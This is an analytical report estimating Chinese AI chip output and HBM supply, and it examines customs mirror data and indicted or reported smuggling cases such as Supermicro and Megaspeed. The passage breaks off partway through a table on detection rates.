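The wafers come from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. A standard wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910C's. If 40% of them worked, each wafer would yield enough dies for 16 chips, at two per chip, and making a million 910Cs a year would take about 5,200 wafers a month, or 12% of SMIC's capacity. At a 20% yield, it would take twice as many. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes the yield or says how SMIC divides its wafers between Ascends and phone processors, so wafer capacity alone does little to narrow down how many Ascends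 are made.

Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips would have needed about 2 million dies, so the TSMC stock could have supplied both years' production with almost a third left over.

That makes past output a poor guide to what China can make by itself. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to produce large numbers of dies in 2025. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, but it can't show where the rest of the chips came from.

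### How many Ascends Huawei made

For its sales database, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by comparing other analysts' counts rather than calculating it from wafers. It settles on about 450,000 chips for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure relies mostly on SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is the most detailed. The market research firm IDC arrived at a similar number, 812,000, in a report that Reuters saw, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

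Jeffrey Kessler, the US commerce official who later testified about H200 exports, gave a much lower figure. He said that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The table also includes counts from the brokerage Bernstein and press reports.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | | 812,000 |
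| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
| McGuire, median case | | 400,000 (910C only) |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 (910C only) |
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | |
| US Commerce Department | | at most 200,000 |

Huawei's revenue is more consistent with the higher chip estimates. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That works out to about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, a little more than Cambricon charged for a weaker chip, but $37,500 per chip for 200,000, well above the price of an H100. Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, in which case he and SemiAnalysis could both be right.

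McGuire's lower figure seems to come partly from a misreading. He says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but it had estimated 805,000 for that year and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. His "aggressive" scenario of 800,000 chips, which he describes as double the highest public estimates, was close to the estimate SemiAnalysis had published three months earlier.

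Converting Ascends to H100e adds another layer of doubt. Different versions of the 910B are rated at anything from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit one. A Monte Carlo simulation over these ratings and the unit counts gives the following:

| Year | From 910Bs | From 910Cs | Total H100e | 90% interval |
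|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 | 40,000 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 460,000 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |

The 2025 interval looks too narrow. Reaching its lower end would take more than 500,000 chips even if all were 910Cs, so the interval excludes several of the estimates above. It also assumes that the chips run at their rated speed. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, whereas its rated speed is 77% of an H100's. At 60%, the 600,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's count would equal 360,000 H100e instead of 460,000.

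### Why memory now limits output

In 2025 Huawei could get more dies than it had high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which Huawei couldn't finish. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

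Most of the HBM in those chips came from a single rush of imports. The US announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between, out of 11.4 million in total. Other suppliers brought the stockpile to about 13 million. A separate report on Huawei by Epoch AI estimates how much of that was left at the start of 2026. In stacks, its calculation runs:

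| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with 20% lost in packaging | 7.6 million |
| Left over | 2.8 million |

After further packaging losses, the remaining stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. This remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips.

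China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate at the end of 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

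CXMT reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times. That figure covers all the memory CXMT sells, at a time when prices were rising, so it doesn't show how much HBM the company makes. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM takes less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers. As of late November, no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier.

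The shortage also shows in Huawei's products. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same dies. The 950PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM. Huawei designed this version for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt and memory speed matters less. The 950DT uses HBM and is meant for work that needs faster memory.

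By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar had also raised prices.

Beijing's negotiating position also suggests that memory is a constraint. In trade talks in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the tools for making it. They didn't ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers.

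Some HBM still reaches China illegally. Analysts suspect that one route has been chip sales through two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. Both companies publish monthly revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled by treating unusual jumps in revenue as HBM sales at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. It calls the estimate highly speculative, since ordinary sales would also raise revenue.

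### The smaller chipmakers

Besides Huawei and Cambricon, at least eight Chinese companies sell AI chips in quantity. The table compares ChinaTalk's running totals with IDC's figures for 2025 alone. The IDC figures for Hygon, Iluvatar and MetaX are their market shares, taken from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, multiplied by IDC's total of 1.65 million Chinese-made cards.

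| Company | Chips to date (ChinaTalk) | H100e (ChinaTalk) | Chips in 2025 (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | about 80,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | about 50,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | |
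| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | about 65,000 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | |

Together these companies have about 204,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the 904,000 that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese-made chips. Huawei accounts for the rest. ChinaTalk's 90% range for all Chinese-made chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million, and much of that uncertainty is about how fast the chips are.

A prospectus can improve on these estimates, but its data ends at a fixed date. This is probably why ChinaTalk's totals for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame run only to about mid-2025.

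The accounts a company publishes after listing can be used to test other people's figures. ChinaTalk's figure of 25,000 MetaX chips and IDC's figure of 65,000 for 2025 can both be right only if MetaX sold at least 40,000 chips after ChinaTalk's count ended. That seems unlikely if the count ended in mid-2025. The growth rates in MetaX's 2026 guidance, which 郑 reports, imply revenue of about 915 million yuan in the first half of 2025 but only 320 million in the third quarter. Unless the fourth quarter was exceptional, IDC must be counting cheaper cards that ChinaTalk leaves out.

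IDC's count of AMD chips raises the same suspicion. IDC counted about 160,000 AMD cards shipped in China in 2025, five times the number of MI308Xs implied by AMD's disclosed sales.

Revenue is less useful for estimating how many AI chips Hygon sells, because the company also sells ordinary server processors. It took in 15 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than Cambricon, but dividing that by the price of an AI chip would give far too high a count.

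Alibaba and Baidu are listed companies, but their chips are almost as hard to count as Huawei's. Much of T-Head's output goes to Alibaba and, like Google's TPUs, never appears as sales. In Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*, Omdia research director He Hui attributes T-Head's high shipments to an early start and "massive internal demand". According to ChinaTalk, T-Head sells 2.8 times as many chips as Cambricon, but only 1.6 times as much compute.

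### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 155,000 to 1.3 million H100e. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, a unit based on a recent Nvidia chip. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited that range to the Senate in June (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). The table converts the IFP range at 2.5 H100e per B300. It converts the other forecasts at 0.77 H100e per 910C and 0.5 per 950, except for Epoch AI's own total.

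| Forecast | Huawei's chips | H100e | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 | Huawei has only Chinese HBM |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million, or 2 million in the high case | 640,000 or 1.3 million | output more than doubles from 2025, half of it 910Cs |
| IFP, cited June 2026 | not given | 155,000–400,000 | not given in the testimony |
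| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Huawei uses every kind of memory it can get |

The forecasts from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI are closer than they look. Epoch AI divides its 1.5 million chips by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | remaining stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
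| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's forecast. The two differ on chips with other memory. SemiAnalysis expected the foreign HBM stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei put the 950PR, which uses slower memory, into mass production. IFP's range is also close to what Chinese HBM alone would allow, so it may leave out chips with other memory.

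McGuire based his forecast on public estimates for 2025, not on the supply of memory chips. He took what he considered the high end of those estimates and assumed continued growth, then doubled everything for his high case. His median of a million chips would be low if Huawei meets its own expectation, reported by the Wall Street Journal, of 1.5 million. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei.

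All these estimates of Huawei's compute come from people who support export controls or think they are working. Patel and colleagues call for tighter controls, McGuire opposed loosening them for the H200, and Feith urged the Senate to strengthen them. IFP's Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China a scaled-down Blackwell chip. Epoch AI's report doesn't recommend a policy, but it attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls.

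Supporters of export controls have a reason to prefer low estimates of Chinese chip output, because low output suggests that the controls work. People who want to sell to China have a reason to prefer high ones, since a strong Huawei makes the controls look pointless. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* raises a longer-term objection, arguing that the controls have sped up China's effort to make its own chips. A forecast for a single year can't test that claim.

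The forecasts aren't independent of one another. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers, and Saif Khan, who co-wrote the IFP paper, commented on Epoch AI's report. Feith cites both McGuire and IFP.

Epoch AI's forecast fits the 2026 evidence best of the four because it includes the chip with slower memory. Downing's report casts doubt on the 240,000 chips that were supposed to use Chinese HBM, but removing all of them would lower the total only to about 760,000 H100e. The 750,000 950PRs contribute three times as much to the total, and their number comes from a press report on Huawei's shipment plans.

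## What customs records show about chips entering China

Customs offices in China and in exporting countries record the goods shipped between them, including foreign AI chips. These records include chips bought by companies that publish no accounts, such as ByteDance. But the records sort goods by product code, and no internationally shared code covers only AI chips or AI servers.

### Why product codes can't isolate AI servers

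Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere. Federal Reserve staff measure AI-related trade by adding up the trade recorded under three of these six-digit codes. The last two columns below, calculated from the staff's monthly data, show how American and Taiwanese records each divided Taiwan's 2024 exports to the United States among the three codes.

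| Code | What it covers | Share in US import records | Share in Taiwan's export records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including servers | 33% | 29% |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | 14% | 58% |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts, including graphics cards | 53% | 12% |

According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia classifies its servers under customs code 8471.50 and its AI chips and graphics cards under 8473.30. These codes also cover company email servers and gaming cards, respectively. A longer code, 8473.30.1180, covers most GPUs, but not all countries report data at that level. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) therefore uses the six-digit code, 8473.30, to compare countries, although it includes many other computer parts.

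The three codes can also miss AI equipment that traders declare under other headings. Switching to the codes for chips wouldn't solve this because, as the Washington think tank AEI points out, a chip inside a computer or phone is counted as part of that device.

Imports under the three codes greatly overstate how close China is to the United States in AI compute. In 2024, China and Hong Kong together imported 77% as much under these codes as the United States did, but Epoch AI estimates that China has obtained only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Part of the difference comes from China's weaker chips, and the import total may count some goods twice if they entered Hong Kong before the mainland. Much of the rest must come from imports of ordinary computers and parts.

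Traders also choose different codes for the same goods. For 2024, the American and Taiwanese totals for servers match almost exactly. But the United States recorded nearly four times as much under "parts" as Taiwan did, and Taiwan recorded nearly five times as much under "other computer units" as the United States did. When the three codes are added together, the two countries' totals differ by about 15%.

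### From customs records to national shares

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports data, launched in October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the method relies on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, joining the finished silicon to its memory and connections. Taiwan's exports are therefore a natural place to start tracking the chips. But manufacturers often build the servers in a third country, which complicates the count. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Mexico and then to Texas should count only once, in the United States.

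China's own chips need separate treatment, since most of them never cross a border. Epoch AI includes them through the production data.

Epoch AI used this method to calculate the compute shares given earlier, 72% for the United States and 10% for China since 2022. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip provides roughly half as much compute as the average elsewhere. The 78% and 18% figures come from an article by 何, which wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. The article's other two figures match Epoch AI's own summary.

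China's share leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs records also can't capture every smuggled chip. If a server's papers list Malaysia as its destination and someone later smuggles it into China, the records will still show it as Malaysian unless an analyst corrects them. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, from a separate model, would be about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If the customs data missed all of those chips, China's true share could be as high as 15%.

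### The surge into Malaysia

Suspicion of rerouting has centred on Malaysia. Taiwan's computer exports there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366%, and shipments began to accelerate right after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware. This timing is what one would expect if dealers were sending chips to China through Malaysia.

But Malaysian demand was growing too. The country had attracted more than $25 billion of data center investment in 18 months, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. By November 2026 it had approved 117 data center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Buyers also had reason to hurry in March 2025, because new US export controls were due to take effect on May 15. The surge in computers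 arriving in Malaysia doesn't by itself show that any of them later left.

Chinese records suggest that most of them didn't go on to China, at least not openly. That one month of Taiwanese shipments was worth half as much as all the servers China recorded as coming from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 combined.

### Two records of the same trade

Most trade between two countries appears in both countries' statistics. Analysts compare these paired records, called mirror trade data, to find goods that only one country recorded. Juniewicz made this comparison for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

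Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well. A dealer who diverts chips breaks US export law, so has good reason to hide where they are going. The Chinese buyer has much less to fear from Chinese customs and may declare the same servers openly.

If the whole gap consisted of servers with eight H100s, at the prices used earlier for Nvidia's sales, it would amount to about 82,000 chips. If the servers held Blackwells instead, it would be about 62,000 chips, or 156,000 H100e. Depending on the chip, the gap would equal between an eighth and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Both chip counts would be lower if the Chinese buyers paid a premium, which seems likely for restricted chips.

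### Innocent explanations for the gap

Some of the servers may have gone through Malaysia without formally entering it. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) explains that traders use free trade zones to regroup and reroute goods without paying local duties. A country may leave such goods out of its export statistics even when the trade is legal, but the country that finally imports them will count them. This could account for much of the gap, but it doesn't rule out smuggling, since smugglers use the same zones.

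The two countries' figures could also differ because importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. Suppose a Malaysian factory builds a server and sells it to a dealer in Singapore, who resells it to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. If such resales account for the missing $3.2 billion, Malaysia's server exports to places like Singapore and Hong Kong should be at least that large, which an analyst could check.

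The same rule weakens the smuggling explanation, because a server built in Taiwan that only passes through Malaysia should appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese. So the $3.8 billion should consist mostly of servers built in Malaysia, unless many importers declared the wrong origin.

Differences in valuation can explain very little of the gap. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but even if those costs added 10% to Malaysia's $0.6 billion, the gap would shrink by only $60 million.

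Inconsistent codes could matter more. In trade between Taiwan and the United States, where there is no need to hide chips from the buyer's country, the two countries' records for a single code differed almost fivefold in 2024, compared with a little over sixfold for the Malaysian gap. Their server records matched well that year, but from January to July 2025 the United States recorded 44% more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan recorded sending. Comparing the totals for related codes is much safer than comparing the server code alone.

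Juniewicz says only that the data are consistent with smuggling, but the headline estimate of more than $3 billion of smuggled chips is nearly the whole gap. That leaves almost no room for the innocent explanations or for servers that contain no AI chips, so the true figure for these shipments could be well below $3 billion. Total smuggling through Malaysia could also be higher than the estimate, because the comparison misses any server that traders declared as something else in both countries.

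### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On June 5, 2026, Malaysian customs officers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport opened a shipment falsely declared as computer components and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. Customs valued the shipment at 52.9 million ringgit, or about US$13 million. The headline of The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) gives the same amount in Singapore dollars.

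On October 15, officers seized another 30 servers there, worth $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In both cases, they said the servers had come from one Asian country and were going to another, but did not name either country.

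The October servers had a declared value of about $407,000 each, close to what a server with eight Blackwells would cost at the prices used above. The June servers had a declared value of about $180,000 each, well below the roughly $311,000 that a server with eight H100s would cost. They may have held fewer or older chips, or the shipper may have understated their value.

Malaysia could seize these shipments because it had changed its export rules. Since July 2025, it has required exporters of high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Most of the period Juniewicz studied came before this change. The two seizures total about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap in the trade data.

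### Shipments that name the chip

Some trade databases list individual shipments with a description of the goods. If the description names an Nvidia model, analysts don't have to infer the contents from a product code. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is less than the price of one server with eight H100s.

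An earlier search of trade records found even less. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. One route went through a Vietnamese company that shares a name with its Chinese customer.

The Malaysian gap is about 240 times as large as everything C4ADS traced, even though C4ADS covered three transit countries and a longer period. Both numbers could be right, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly and would have missed any that a smuggler declared as "computer components". The traced shipments are good evidence that diversion happens and of the routes it takes, but very weak evidence of its scale. Analysts could estimate the scale from the mirror data, but only if they can rule out the innocent explanations for the gap.

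### China's own records

Chinese documents sometimes reveal more than those of the countries the chips passed through. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers lacked the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, which is within the normal range for an H100. The buyers may have paid little or no premium, or they may have bought older chips at inflated prices.

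Loan documents can be more specific, because a lender wants to know exactly which equipment it can claim. Documents filed in China list an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, at a Shanghai facility as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). A separate record lists a GB200 server at the same facility and names Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte says it shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

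*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today, says two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Huang, the founder of the cloud company Megaspeed.

The loan is oddly large for one rack. Epoch AI treats $50,000 per chip as a ceiling for typical GB200 racks, and at that price 72 chips would cost $3.6 million, about a quarter of the loan. A GB300 rack costs somewhat more, but probably not four times as much. Either the rack was very expensive in China or the lender had other security.

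Such documents may not stay available, given what happened to the Chinese websites cited in earlier supercomputer reports. A lender or university that wants to avoid attention can also leave the chip's name out of its next filing.

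## Estimates of smuggled chips from indictments and press reports

Estimates of smuggling start with the schemes that prosecutors and reporters have exposed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a dozen from 2024 and 2025. In total, about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e) were allegedly diverted or missing. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of that compute. The other ten each involve between six and about 10,000 chips.

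The evidence for these cases varies in strength. The Supermicro figures come from an indictment, and one defendant has since pleaded guilty. The Megaspeed figures come from reporters who compared import records with an inventory. Reporters have also interviewed people who sell banned chips inside China, but these sellers mostly give round numbers that nobody can check.

### The Supermicro indictment

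In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, a California server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The nominal buyer, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, bought about $2.5 billion in servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

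The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that company bought, not of those that reached China. Prosecutors give a figure for servers sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. They also allege that most of the servers in the scheme ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes a total of between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, with B200s making up half of the chips. That is about $31,000 per chip, roughly the price of the chips alone. But the company bought complete servers, which by the estimate given earlier cost about 38% more than the chips inside them. At server prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 55,000 chips, or 97,000 H100e. The $510 million would buy about 10,000 Blackwells or 13,000 H100s.

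An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" when announcing the charges. That is probably loose wording, since even $510 million would buy more than a thousand eight-chip servers.

One of the defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it hard to argue that no diversion occurred, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Ron Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Evidence at the trial may narrow the range. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

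Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in August that an internal investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*). Patel writes that Nvidia generally responds to cases like this by saying that it follows the export rules and can't see where hardware goes after it leaves authorised channels.

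### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inventory

Megaspeed is a neocloud in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 of them since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion. The count came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and more than half of the chips were Blackwells, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. But when Nvidia took an inventory at Megaspeed's data centers, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as missing, assumes that 80% of them were Blackwells, and counts them as 111,000 H100e.

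Chips missing from an inventory may have arrived after it was taken, so they aren't necessarily in China. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Malaysian trade records showing that the company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. By the middle of that month, Nvidia had already told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything in place. If the GB300s arrived after those checks, the number of missing chips falls to about 32,500.

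Nvidia may also have been working from an incomplete list. Stanciuc describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the figures Nvidia gave US officials for chips sold through its hardware partners. If Nvidia didn't know about the missing sales, its staff may not have known to look for those chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it found.

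Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Crypto News Navigator reported that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells, although Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000.

These numbers can't all be right. If only a few thousand of the 86,000 chips in the inventory were Blackwells, more than 80,000 were older models. But if more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older ones. The customs count may have missed some older chips, since Bloomberg gave it as a minimum, or the teams may have looked for Blackwells at only some of the sites. If the customs count is too low, more than 50,000 chips could be missing.

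Nvidia and Megaspeed both deny that Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia says the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed says that inspections by the US Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations. A clean inspection isn't conclusive, though, because prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors.

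In November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). As of November 11, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The two departments also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The GB300s arrived five months later, possibly from a server maker that already had them. The date when Nvidia stopped selling therefore doesn't show when Megaspeed stopped receiving chips.

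With so much in dispute, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips went to China.

### What sellers in China told reporters

Selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal, so some dealers there advertise openly and talk to journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many received dozens of chips each month. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that August and spoke to 11 sellers. One said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

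The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of banned AI chips had reached China in roughly the three months after the United States restricted sales of the H20. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that. The B200 was the most sought-after chip and the easiest to find.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. The estimate depends on resellers' markups. In the two cases where Epoch AI gives both prices, buyers in China paid about 1.3 and 2.1 times the manufacturer's price. At those markups, $1 billion would buy 15,000 to 24,000 chips of the same mix, so Epoch AI's figure is at the top of the range.

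The Financial Times and Supermicro totals can't simply be added together, because they may count some of the same chips. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors describe went to China in the same period, and the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products. With the same markups, those servers would have resold for between $650 million and $1.05 billion, so this one scheme could explain most or all of what the reporters found. But the reporters may have found mostly other chips, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how much the two totals overlap.

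The Supermicro allegations suggest that the total trade in smuggled chips was larger than earlier reporting implied. Before the indictment, when Chinese companies were planning data centers with 115,000 banned Nvidia chips, Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people who knew about US investigations or the Chinese black market. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, none knew of a network that could gather 100,000 such chips in one place. This gave some reason to doubt that large smuggling networks existed. The allegations don't contradict what these people said, since the servers were shipped over two years and may have gone to many buyers.

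### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling in two ways and then blends the results. One method starts from the known cases and adds an allowance for smuggling that nobody has found:

smuggled compute = compute in known cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that appears in the known cases. Nobody can measure it without knowing the total, so Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects the rate to be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

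Dividing all 282,000 H100e by 25% gives 1.13 million H100e. Epoch AI's result from this method is only 530,000 H100e because Epoch AI discounts the cases before dividing. The table below approximates those discounts by using the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two large cases and counting the small cases in full.

| Case | H100e at face value | Share assumed to reach China | H100e after discount |
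|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,500 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,250 |

Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which reduces the total to 153,000 H100e. Dividing this by the detection rate gives the following totals.

| Detection rate | Cases at face value | Cases after discounts |
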